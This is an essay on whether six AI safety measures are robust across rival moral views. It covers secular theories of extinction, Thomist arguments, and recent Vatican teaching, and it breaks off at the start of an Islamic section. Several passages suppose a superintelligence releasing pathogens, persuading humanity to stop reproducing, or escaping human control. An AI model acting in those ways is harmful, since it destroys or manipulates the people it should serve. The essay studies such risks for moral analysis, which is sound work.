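# Religious and non-Western moral traditions in judgments of robust AI interventions

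## How an AI safety measure is tested against rival moral views

An AI safety measure is an action meant to make advanced artificial intelligence safer, such as a treaty, a research programme or a law. A measure is robust when people with rival moral views all judge it worth taking, each for their own reasons. Robustness is useful in practice because nobody has settled which moral view is correct, and a treaty or a law needs support from people who disagree about that.

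The moral views in such a test are usually secular and Western, such as utilitarianism, theories of rights and theories of fair agreement. Billions of people follow other moral traditions, and six matter here: Catholic, Islamic, Buddhist, Confucian, indigenous and Ubuntu (a southern African ethics built around relationships). There is some precedent for including them. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021) examined what the thought of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, implies about dangers that could end humanity.

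### Three positions on extinction

Much of the concern about advanced AI is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, could kill everyone. Estimates of that risk vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from badly aligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of the danger, puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. How much is worth sacrificing to lower the risk depends on these estimates and on what would make extinction bad, which moral views disagree about.

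The process of going extinct, in which people suffer and die, is different from the state of being extinct, in which no people are left.

On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early death that bring it about. The empty world afterwards adds no further harm, since nobody is there to miss anything. Jan Narveson argued in the 1960s that if everyone freely chose to have no children, nothing bad would have happened, so nobody has a duty to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion in 2017 from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Equivalence theorists still take the danger from AI seriously, because they would count eight billion violent deaths as the worst catastrophe possible. Nobody could honestly tell the last generation that humanity would continue, so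 they would also feel a despair that survivors of ordinary disasters are spared.

On a further-loss view, a world without people is a loss in addition to any deaths that bring it about. Derek Parfit made the idea famous by comparing a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, which he thought many times worse. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad lists what Parfit and others take the second war to destroy: all the lives that people would have gone on to live, projects left unfinished for good, every nation, culture and family, and all further art and science. Carl Sagan calculated that a stable population living hundred-year lives for another ten million years would come to 500 trillion people. Other losses don't depend on the number of people. Samuel Scheffler pointed out that much of what people value, such as singing, friendship and good jokes,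 consists of human activity and would disappear with humanity. On a further-loss view, even a gentle, voluntary end is a tragedy. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Pro-extinctionists think human extinction would be better than humanity continuing to exist. Some think so because they believe life holds too much suffering, others because of the harm people do to the rest of the living world. Nearly all abhor killing. David Benatar, the best-known living defender of the position, accepts extinction only if it comes about because people stop having children. Exceptions such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for exterminating humanity with engineered pathogens, are a small minority within an already small group.

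Two stories show how much the three positions differ. In the first, a superintelligence releases a set of pathogens and everyone dies within a week. Holders of all three positions condemn the killing, though most pro-extinctionists would add that the world left behind is an improvement. In the second, the system persuades everyone by honest argument that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years. The equivalence theorist has no objection, the further-loss theorist sees a colossal loss, and the pro-extinctionist is pleased. A law forbidding AI systems to argue against having children would therefore look pointless to the equivalence theorist, urgent to the further-loss theorist and harmful to the pro-extinctionist.

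The meaning of human extinction also depends on who counts as humanity. Riedener uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". A superintelligence built on Earth fits that description, so if it killed everyone and survived, that might not count as extinction under this definition. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who give great weight to the far future, likewise use "human" for any descendants with at least our moral status, biological or not. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must not happen but disagree about whether to accept an AI successor, meaning an AI system that takes humanity's place and has, or might have, experiences of its own.

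### Sign, verdict and robust set

The sign of a measure, on a given moral view, is whether the measure does good or harm by that view's standards, regardless of how much. A verdict is the judgment on the measure that follows from the view: approval, conditional approval, objection, or silence where the view has no bearing on the matter. The robust set contains the measures that pass a stated test across all the views consulted. The test must be stated because the result depends on it. "Every view approves" is stricter than "no view objects", because a silent view fails a measure on the first test but not on the second. Whether the set grows or shrinks as more views are added depends partly on the choice of test.

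An example with two secular views and invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an agreement to develop AI more slowly would cut the chance of human extinction this century from 20% to 18%.

Someone with an equivalence view judges the measure by how many people would die. Lowering the risk of death for eight billion people by two percentage points averts 160 million expected deaths, so this person would approve of the measure.

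A total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible across all of time, holds a further-loss view and has to put a value on the future as well. Thorstad starts from a Simple Model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing of value comes after extinction. The chance of getting through *i* centuries is then (1 − *r*)^*i*, and adding up the centuries gives the future an expected value of

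*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth. Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r* (this century plus everything expected after it). The action is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. In the example *f* is one tenth, so the slowdown is worth a tenth of a century of human existence, and the verdict is positive again.

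Both would vote for the agreement, so on these two views it belongs to the robust set. But their reasons differ, which makes their consensus fragile. Suppose that slower AI also means slower medicine, and that 200 million people now alive die of diseases that faster AI would have cured. For the equivalence theorist, the slowdown now loses more lives than it saves, so they object to it. The total utilitarian might value a century of human existence at about ten billion lives. A tenth of that is a billion, which still outweighs the 200 million. This one new fact removes the measure from the robust set, although neither person has changed their moral view.

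The size of a measure's value is even less settled than its sign. Thorstad's main argument is that pessimism about existential risk tends to lower the value of reducing it, because a future that stays dangerous probably won't last long. In one variant of the model, each century's value grows with the square of its distance from the present. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5*v* if the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950*v* if it is 0.2%. Two total utilitarians who agree on every moral question could therefore value the same measure differently by a factor of about ten thousand. A common reply is that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries, so even a pessimist should value survival now very highly. Thorstad thinks this is poorly supported. Showing that a measure is robust establishes only that its value has the same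 sign on every view, which is fairly modest, and people who all approve of the measure may still disagree about how much money it deserves.

### Six measures, as they stand in late 2026

The same six measures go to every tradition. They differ a lot in how far along they are, and in whom they would bind.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend. It is probably the least controversial of the six, and it already has money and staff. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen the model's safeguards and bring it closer to human values. Dozens of its engineers had already moved from building capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following.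 Smaller research projects continued.

A negotiated slowdown is an agreement among states or firms to develop the most capable AI more slowly, or to stop short of superintelligence. Calls for one piled up during 2026:

- In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development deliberately. They did not ask for a slowdown now; they want the option.
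- The same month the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.
- In September, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other.
- On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The same day OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) recounts.

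Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose the most demanding version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence and verify that it has stopped. A 2025 report with the same title puts the United States and China at the head of the coalition that would enforce the limits. Scher and colleagues think their plan would work technically if states adopted it today, but they concede that the political will does not exist.

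The record so far supports them. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. But President Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Firms that want to slow down together also worry that a court might treat their pact as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

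A lethal-decision ban would prohibit letting machines decide to kill. The weapons it covers use sensor data to choose and attack targets without a person approving the strike, so the operator may not know whom they will hit, or when and where. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that a remotely controlled drone is not necessarily one of these weapons, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a binding protocol to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

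The UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules. The forum decides by consensus, so any state can block a text, and activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular for the weak result. More encouragingly, the US Treasury Secretary said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this.

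Under outside audits with liability, independent experts check AI developers, who are legally liable for the harm they cause. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for most of this. Government bodies or licensed auditors would test models and could stop the release of a dangerous one, and evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do in banks. UA.News adds that companies would still be liable for damage even if they followed the rules. Existing oversight is weaker. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and two months later Ya Libnan counted no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. Followers of a moral tradition with a strong teaching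 on economic justice might well take that objection seriously, since it concerns who pays and who gains.

AI welfare protections are rules that guard AI systems against possible suffering. They might limit experiments that could distress a system, or require developers to check it for signs of experience before deploying it. Such steps have mostly been small and voluntary. In 2025, Anthropic let some of its models end abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. People who are sure that no machine can feel anything will see little point in these protections, so this measure divides opinion more sharply than the others.

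A single secured project is a state-backed effort to build the most capable AI first and keep others from doing so. The argument for it is that a leader without rivals can take the time to be careful. The argument against it is that it would give one government enormous power. In November 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme of this sort, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project. Two years later development is still spread across several competing firms, but the motive for a single project is clear. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes a race for superintelligence, which is expected to give the winner a strategic advantage that no rival could match. It also warns that the race keeps states from building the institutions they would need to cooperate on shared risks. The single project therefore conflicts with the negotiated slowdown, and probably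 few traditions would approve of both.

### Three questions for each tradition

Judging these measures by a tradition requires answering three questions. None of the six traditions has a settled teaching on, for example, embedded evaluators, so the verdict depends heavily on the answers.

Which safety measures help depends on whether and why human extinction is bad. Riedener (2022), in *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective*, argues that driving ourselves extinct would be a complete failure to fulfil our God-given nature and a radical form of hubris. As in a further-loss view, more is at stake than pain and early death. But hubris is a fault in what people do, so the charge of hubris applies much more clearly to a reckless race to superintelligence than to an unlucky asteroid strike. A total utilitarian would not distinguish between the two if they were equally deadly.

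Much of the case for banning machines from making lethal decisions rests on human dignity, the worth that a person has simply as a person, whatever their use to others. The International Committee of the Red Cross objects that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, a problem that better engineering might one day solve. It also insists that nobody should ever hand life-and-death decisions to machines. If the wrong lies in a machine making the decision at all, greater accuracy would not answer this second objection. Concerns about dignity can also extend well beyond weapons. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote against a "handover" of society to AI because he was worried about people losing control of their common life. A tradition in which dignity includes self-government would have grounds to object to such a handover even if people were treated well under it.

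What to think of AI welfare protections depends largely on whether a machine could have moral standing, that is, whether anyone could owe it consideration for its own sake. The question also affects how to judge human extinction. Someone who thinks a machine could matter as much as a person may accept or even welcome an AI successor, while someone who thinks no machine could matter at all would see a universe populated only by AI as being as empty as a lifeless one.

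A tradition includes schools that have argued with each other for centuries, and they dispute who may speak for it. "The Buddhist verdict" or "the Islamic verdict" on a treaty is therefore shorthand for what follows from particular texts and authorities, which other schools in the same tradition may reject.

The other caution is that a tradition includes factual beliefs as well as values. Riedener's argument depends on the existence of a God who gave human beings a nature. Someone who expects to be reborn may doubt that anyone would cease to exist if every human body died, and someone who believes God has fixed when the world will end may give a very different estimate of the chance that a machine will end it. Secular views also involve factual beliefs, as the two utilitarians with different risk estimates showed. A conflict between a religious and a secular verdict may therefore have little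 to do with morality. The two sides might want the same things but disagree about what the world is like, in which case moral argument about the treaty would not settle their disagreement.

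## Catholic teaching: dignity, due care and machines without inner life

The Catholic Church, which has about 1.4 billion members, publishes its teaching through a central authority, so its verdict on AI is easier to find than those of most religions. The Vatican has issued two long documents on AI since the start of 2025. Riedener, who works from the principles of Aquinas, gives a more detailed argument than these documents do about what would make human extinction bad. Aquinas's writings are not themselves official teaching, but Catholic moral theology still draws on them heavily.

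### Extinction as failure, pride and loss

Riedener limits his argument to cases where humans cause their own extinction and no other intelligence takes their place. He also treats humanity as a single agent that can do wrong collectively, much as a company can pollute a river even if no single employee decided to. He asks what humanity owes, which may differ from what any one person owes.

His first argument is about natural law. Aquinas thought that God governs the universe by a plan, and that people live well by following it. They can't see the plan in this life, but they can see its effects, as someone can learn about the sun from its rays. These effects include the inclinations God gave to human beings. Aquinas lists three: to preserve themselves, which people share with everything that exists; to have and raise children, which they share with other animals; and to seek what reason finds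 good, above all the truth about God. The second inclination gives rise to a duty to continue the species. The duty falls on people as a group, so a nun does nothing wrong by having no children as long as others have them.

If humanity ended itself, it would break this duty about as badly as anyone could. Riedener calls this "a total moral failure of us as a species". The whole species would fail, whereas ordinarily only some people do. It would fail at every human good at once, since friendship, study and prayer all need living people, and no later generation could put things right.

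Riedener argues that the many modern Christians who reject Aquinas's natural-law conclusions about sex can still accept this argument. Whatever natural law implies about contraception or same-sex couples, it can hardly permit the species to end itself without heirs. Catholics who follow official teaching have less need to separate the argument from those conclusions, because the Church still holds that contraception is wrong. But Christians have not always agreed that having children is good. Riedener notes that Paul seems to have thought universal celibacy would be best, and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered reproduction evil.

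The second argument is about pride. Aquinas thought people could miss their purpose through sloth or by giving in to their lower appetites, but that the gravest way was to aim too high and act as if they were God. A proud person resists God, rather than failing through ignorance or weakness. The power to decide who lives and who dies belongs to God alone. Most of the ways people could wipe themselves out involve a technology they wrongly thought they could control. By overestimating their mastery, they would have made a life-and-death decision for everyone alive and everyone who might have lived.

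An accident isn't obviously a decision. Engineers who took every reasonable precaution and still had an accident seem unlucky rather than proud. The argument is much stronger against people who know the danger and go ahead anyway.

Riedener's third argument is about what the universe would lose. For Aquinas, human beings are the only physical creatures made in God's image, because only they can know him, and this makes them different in kind from other animals. Riedener says that on standard utilitarianism, a world of flourishing societies differs only in degree from a world containing one lizard that enjoys the sun. For Aquinas, the lizard's world lacks a whole kind of goodness, and creation needs many kinds of goodness to be perfect.

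These arguments are independent, so a Christian could reject one and keep the others. They also cover somewhat different cases. If a machine persuaded everyone by honest argument to stop having children, nobody would die early, but humanity would still fail to fulfil its natural purpose and creation would still lose its most valuable part. If an asteroid killed everyone, the loss to creation would be the same, but nobody would have caused it. Riedener thinks failing to guard against asteroids would still be a serious moral failure, though perhaps a lesser one.

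All this makes the Thomist position a further-loss view, but it depends much less on the size of the future than the utilitarian version does. Riedener imagines humanity surviving for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for a hundred years, which comes to 10^17 lives. On the utilitarian version, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) is then worth as much as saving a billion people for certain. If humanity is likely to die out in a few centuries anyway, most of that value disappears, which is Thorstad's point about pessimism. On the Thomist view, though, humanity would have failed completely if it destroyed itself next year, whether it could have lasted another thousand years or another billion. Two Thomists with very different forecasts could therefore agree on how much prevention matters.

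### Whether God would allow it

The obvious theological objection is that people do not need to do anything about the risk of human extinction, because an all-powerful God who loves humanity will either prevent it or allow it only for the best.

Riedener answers with an analogy to road safety. Christians check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. Every accident may fit God's plan, and believers may find comfort in that, but God's reasons are beyond human understanding, so people can't use them to decide how to drive. The philosopher Dominic Roser has suggested that Christians should give up some control over events. Riedener finds this halfway position unstable because he thinks God's existence would call for either full caution or none. He also doubts that many Christians believe they may check their brakes half as often as atheists.

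In a better version of the objection, extinction is a special case because God has made promises about it. After the flood, he promised Noah that no flood would ever again destroy all life. Christ's death to redeem humanity might also seem futile if humanity perished two thousand years later. The New Testament probably offers a stronger reason. Paul told the Christians of Thessalonica that some believers would still be alive when Christ returned, and Christians profess in the creeds that he will judge the living and the dead. If there must be living people for him to judge, humanity can't die out before then.

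Riedener doubts that such passages justify much confidence. He argues that if all the misery in history is compatible with God's care, extinction might be too. He adds that the Bible contains more grim visions of the end than promises of a boundless future, and he cites Revelation 20, in which the nations gather for war just before the earth and the heavens vanish. That chapter is weaker evidence than he suggests, because fire from heaven destroys the armies, rather than human weapons, and the next chapter describes a new earth where God lives among people. Someone who trusts the promises could reasonably say that Riedener hasn't shown extinction to be possible.

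Even so, the promises justify much less inaction than they first seem to. A superintelligence that killed all but a thousand people would not break a promise that some will survive. God might also keep his promise through human effort. In the Acts of the Apostles, an angel tells Paul during a storm that nobody on his ship will die. Paul believes the promise, but when the sailors try to slip away in the ship's boat, he warns the soldiers that they can't be saved unless the sailors stay, and the soldiers cut the boat loose. Aquinas similarly held that God carries out much of his plan through the actions of creatures.

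The promises do affect the estimate of risk. A Catholic who is certain that humanity will last until Christ returns should put the chance of earlier extinction at zero. They would then have to justify expensive safety measures by the deaths these could prevent among people alive now, as equivalence theorists do. That is reason enough for most measures, so this Catholic and Riedener would rarely support different ones, even though they disagree about what will happen.

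### Due care and forbidden means

Aquinas's doctrine of double effect holds that it is always wrong to aim at an evil, but that it can be permissible to cause one as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good. The standard example is a person who kills an attacker while trying only to save their own life. The doctrine is relevant to AI because hardly anyone who builds AI intends to kill everyone.

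Riedener thinks this does not excuse reckless development. The good has to be in proportion to the harm, and the harmful act has to be necessary for the good. With AI, the possible harm is enormous, and there are safer ways to get nearly all the benefits. He compares carrying on as usual to speeding through a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. Aquinas himself says that someone who kills by accident, without taking "due care", is in a sense guilty of homicide.

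Aquinas's doctrine is harder to apply to AI risk because it deals with effects that people know will follow, and nobody knows that AI will cause extinction. Elsewhere he says that when unforeseen consequences follow an action only by accident and seldom, they don't make it any better or worse. Taken literally, that could excuse a 5% chance of killing everyone. Riedener replies that Aquinas must be wrong, because it is wrong to throw stones off a cliff even if they would kill someone below only one time in twenty. He thinks Aquinas would have seen this if he had had the concept of expected value. The stone example is convincing, but Riedener is using it to correct Aquinas, not to apply him, so a strict Thomist could reject his argument at this step.

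Another worry is that extinction is remote. Christian charity begins with the people nearby, such as the wounded man by the road in the parable of the Good Samaritan, and Aquinas says that people should love those closest to them more. A Christian might conclude that helping the poor of their own city comes before protecting the far future.

Riedener replies that avoiding extinction is the same kind of duty as not killing, rather than a form of charity. Charity is a positive duty, to do something for others, and an imperfect one, because it leaves people some choice about whom to help and how much. The duty not to kill is negative, because it requires people to refrain from something, and perfect, because it binds them every time. Distance in time doesn't weaken the duty not to cause extinction, since planting a bomb that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as planting one that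 will kill someone next month. Nor can anyone make up for breaking it with good works elsewhere, just as donating to a hospital doesn't entitle the donor to run people over. A utilitarian would compare reducing extinction risk with relieving poverty and fund whichever does more good, but Riedener thinks that Christians may not make this trade.

This matters for the hypothetical slowdown in which 200 million people die because medical cures are delayed. A Thomist can't settle the question by subtraction, as the equivalence theorist did, because curing disease is a positive duty, and fulfilling it doesn't justify endangering everyone. The cures still count, because they are part of the good that developers intend, which must be proportionate to the risk. But slower development would eventually deliver most of the cures, so the dangerous route isn't necessary for them. The Thomist would probably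 still support the slowdown.

I find it less clear who has this perfect duty.

A company that trains a dangerous model is doing something it must not do. A farmer in Peru isn't training one, so if she gives money to an AI safety charity, she is helping to prevent other people's wrongdoing. That looks like an ordinary positive duty, which she may weigh against supporting her parish's soup kitchen. Riedener avoids this problem by treating humanity as the agent, which he admits is controversial. He still concludes that Christians should support risk reduction, even if they give considerably less to traditional charity. His argument seems strong for AI developers and the governments that regulate them, but much weaker for everyone else.

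Thomism forbids some ways of reducing extinction risk, whatever they would achieve. A Thomist may not kill an innocent scientist even if this lowered the chance of extinction, whereas a utilitarian would presumably have to approve. Thomists generally may not lie or steal to reduce the risk either. Riedener expects this to make little difference in practice, because research and treaties don't require anyone to kill, lie or steal.

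### What the Vatican has written about the danger

In January 2025, the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et nova* with the approval of Pope Francis. Three of its 117 paragraphs, 101 to 103, deal with the survival of humanity. The departments note that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in the technology, and they write that this danger "demands serious attention". They consider the possible misuse of AI by people with malicious intentions a more immediate and pressing concern. To keep humanity from destroying itself, they ask for a clear stand against every application of technology that inherently threatens human life and dignity.

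These paragraphs are part of a discussion of war, and they present the danger as a short step from machines that kill precisely to machines that kill on a vast scale. This is quite different from the scenario that worries many AI researchers, in which a superintelligence pursues goals of its own. The Vatican comes closer to that scenario in paragraph 45, where it warns that people may lose control of AI systems as the systems learn more independently. It asks how people can make sure that AI works for their good and not against them, which is the question alignment research tries to answer. The ranking of misuse above loss of control is a judgment about the world in early 2025, so the Church could revise it without changing any moral teaching.

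Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum novarum*, the encyclical on capital and labour that began modern Catholic social teaching (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) reports that it is Leo's first encyclical and has five chapters and 245 numbered points. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. According to one early commentary, *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the letter's main advance over the 2025 document is in its scope and authority, since it comes from the pope himself rather than from Vatican departments.

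Leo is concerned about survival, but also about "new forms of dehumanisation", as LaPresse quotes him. In the same passage, he says that humanity faces a choice, and that one option is to build a new Tower of Babel. In the biblical story, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God scatters them. The story is a classic picture of the pride that Aquinas described, so Leo and Riedener have a similar fault in mind.

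Several paragraphs directly concern AI safety. In paragraph 106, Leo argues for a slower pace. In paragraph 107, he says that aligning AI with moral values is not enough if a few people decide what those values are, and in paragraph 110 he writes about disarming AI. In paragraphs 115 to 117 and 126, he insists that nothing may ever replace or surpass humanity. None of these passages mentions AI causing human extinction.

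Leo's case for going slower therefore doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of that risk. If researchers proved that AI could never kill everyone, Riedener's argument would no longer apply, but Leo's would be as strong as before. Support for a slower pace should be more stable among Catholics who follow Leo than among the two secular theorists in the earlier example, who reached their verdicts by calculation. Leo is also harder to satisfy than Riedener, because he would object to a superintelligence that surpassed humanity even if it never harmed anyone.

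### Machines without inner life

In paragraphs 98 and 99 of the encyclical, Leo states that AI has no experiences. The Vatican had set out much of the reasoning in a document a year earlier. It described human intelligence as a power of the whole person, body and soul, which includes loving, choosing and desiring as well as solving problems. When engineers call a machine intelligent, they mean that it performs certain tasks. The Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's, measures only this performance. Footnote 10 adds that even if a general AI came to seem truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature".

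The reasons behind the footnote are not equally strong, and some concern only present technology. The Vatican observes that AI lacks a body, doesn't grow up through lived experience, and can't "currently" replicate moral discernment. An engineer might respond by building a robot that learns over many years among people. The footnote has to depend on a more permanent reason, the Christian belief that the human intellect belongs to a soul that transcends matter. Someone who doesn't believe in such a soul has much less reason to accept the footnote.

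The same belief protects people who can do very little. The Vatican says a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements, and cites an unborn child, an unconscious person and an older person who is suffering as examples. If dignity doesn't come from abilities, people can't lose it by losing abilities, and a machine can't gain it by acquiring them. It is harder to explain why an unconscious patient keeps moral standing under secular theories that tie it to mental abilities.

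Alan Turing anticipated the religious objection in the 1950 paper that proposed his test. He asked why an all-powerful God could not give a soul to a machine, as he gives one to a child whose parents made its body. A Thomist can reply that a soul is what makes a living body alive, and a computer isn't a living body. This answers Turing about computers, but it would not settle whether an artificial organism could have a soul.

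The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, says that people should not make animals suffer needlessly, although no animal is a person. So to dismiss concern for an AI system's welfare, one must show both that it is not a person and that it feels nothing. The case that it feels nothing depends heavily on Leo's paragraphs 98 and 99. Whether a system has experiences seems to be at least partly a question of fact, and Catholics may wonder how much authority a pope has on such questions.

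Riedener deliberately leaves open the case of AI successors. He asks whether humanity, if it turned itself into a non-human AI and left mankind behind, would have missed its purpose or fulfilled it through its ingenuity, and whether the change would be an act of pride or a proper use of its powers. He also wonders whether the universe would have lost its most valuable part or gained a more perfect form of reason.

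Official Catholic teaching strongly supports the view that a universe populated only by AI would count as one in which humanity had gone extinct, however intelligent the AI was. A machine without a soul or experiences does not bear God's image, so it can't replace what creation would lose. The Vatican calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity" and faults those who hope to leave human biology behind for treating the body as an obstacle when it is part of the person. Leo's rule against replacing humanity leads to the same conclusion.

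### Verdicts on the six measures

The official texts address only some of the six measures directly. The other verdicts are inferences, and other Catholics might draw different ones.

| Measure | Verdict | What the Church states | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Approves on conditions | AI must serve people's good, and a few must not set its values | Support for the research itself |
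| Negotiated slowdown | Approves | Development should go more slowly | Support for an agreement among states or firms |
| Lethal-decision ban | Approves | No machine should choose to kill | Nothing of importance |
| Outside audits with liability | Approves | Those who make and use AI must answer for its effects | Support for independent auditors |
| AI welfare protections | Objects | AI has no experiences and is not a person | The objection to protective rules |
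| Single secured project | Objects | Concentrated power and arms races are dangerous | The objection to this kind of project |

The ban on lethal decisions by machines has the clearest support. The Vatican repeats Francis's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and his statement that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." It argues that machines lack the human capacity for moral judgment, which more accurate targeting would not give them. It also fears that such weapons make war easier to start, when war should be a last resort. Leo returns to lethal decisions in paragraphs 197 to 200 of the encyclical. The Church wants more than a treaty that merely regulates these weapons, but Francis asked for more human control as a first step, so Catholics could support a partial agreement on the way to a ban.

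The condition attached to alignment research matters more than the approval of it. The Vatican wants AI systems to be trustworthy, secure and robust, and few Catholics would object to research that makes them so. But a company that trains its models to follow values chosen by its own staff has met only part of Leo's demand. The Church also teaches subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should not take over decisions that smaller ones can make well. This suggests giving families, local communities and nations some say over how AI behaves, though it doesn't settle what an engineer should do when they disagree.

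The case for a negotiated slowdown combines Leo's call for a slower pace with Riedener's duty of care. The Church would probably support a treaty, judging by the Holy See's decision to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017. The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 would satisfy the wish for a slower pace. But Catholics who take literally the idea that nothing may ever surpass humanity should prefer a permanent limit, because building superintelligence in 2041 would be as objectionable as building it now. They would have no reason to oppose AI in general, since the Vatican describes technological progress as part of God's plan and welcomes the use of AI in farming, education and disaster relief.

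Outside audits fit a long-standing Catholic concern with responsibility. The Vatican argues that only people can be morally responsible, so somebody must answer for what an AI system does at every stage. It wants regulation to hold all legal entities accountable for their use of AI and its consequences. This is close to liability, although the Vatican's text doesn't specify who should inspect the developers. The Vatican would sympathise with David Sacks's complaint that regulation favours the biggest labs, because it also worries about a few companies controlling AI and keeping most of its value. Catholics would have good reason to want lower costs for small firms, but not to abandon the audits.

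Catholic teaching is more likely to object to AI welfare protections than to be silent on them. Rules that protect a being without experiences would be pointless, but the Vatican also says that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person, and rules that assume a machine can suffer would encourage that confusion. The objection would not cover every protection. Aquinas opposed cruelty to animals partly because it makes people cruel to one another, and the Vatican worries that children who get used to chatbots will treat other people transactionally too. A Catholic could therefore accept a model that ends abusive conversations, for the sake of the user's character. A Catholic who thinks that Leo has not settled whether machines have experiences might also accept precautions that are easy to take, for the machine's own sake.

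Catholic premises offer an argument for a single secured project, but stronger objections to it. If rival developers were about to cause a catastrophe and only one careful state could prevent it, the duty of care might seem to favour the project. However, the project would give a handful of officials the power over AI's values that Leo does not want a few people to have, and racing to finish first is hard to reconcile with disarming AI. Keeping other countries from catching up might also require sabotage or war, and a Thomist could not accept the killing of innocent people even to save humanity. International control would ease some of these worries. But if the project's purpose were still to build a superintelligence, its goal would be a machine that surpasses humanity, which Leo says must never exist.

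## Islamic ethics: stewardship, protected interests and the Last Hour

Islam has about 1.9 billion followers and no equivalent of the pope. A Muslim who wants to know whether Islamic law allows something can ask a mufti, a jurist qualified to give opinions. But the opinion, called a fatwa, has much less authority than a papal encyclical, and another mufti may disagree with it. The largest Islamic institutions have published several statements on AI since 2025, though hardly anything on whether it could end humanity. An Islamic verdict on the six measures therefore has to come mostly from the method jurists use for new questions.

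### How jurists reach a verdict

Islamic law sorts actions into five classes: obligatory, recommended, permissible, disliked and forbidden. To classify something new, a jurist first looks to the Qur'an and the sunna, the example Muhammad set by his words and deeds. If these don't settle the matter, Sunni jurists ask whether earlier scholars agreed on it, or whether it resembles a case already decided. Shi'i jurists mostly reject this kind of analogy and give reason a larger role.

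The oldest sources contain nothing about AI, so jurists also have to ask what the law is for. Al-Ghazali, a theologian who died in 1111, gave what became the standard answer, that the law protects religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Some things are essential to these interests, some are needs whose absence causes hardship, and some are enhancements that make life better. Essentials take priority when these conflict.

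Jurists also use legal maxims, short rules that sum up many decisions. The most important one for AI is that preventing harm takes precedence over gaining benefits. When every option is harmful, people should choose the lesser harm, and a few may have to bear a harm to spare everyone else. Jurists can also "block the means", which means forbidding something lawful in itself because of what it leads to.

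Applying any of these maxims takes judgment. If preventing harm always came first, no surgeon could operate, so jurists let a large benefit justify a small harm. Their model for weighing the two is Qur'an 2:219, where God says that wine and gambling do people some good but that the sin in them is greater.

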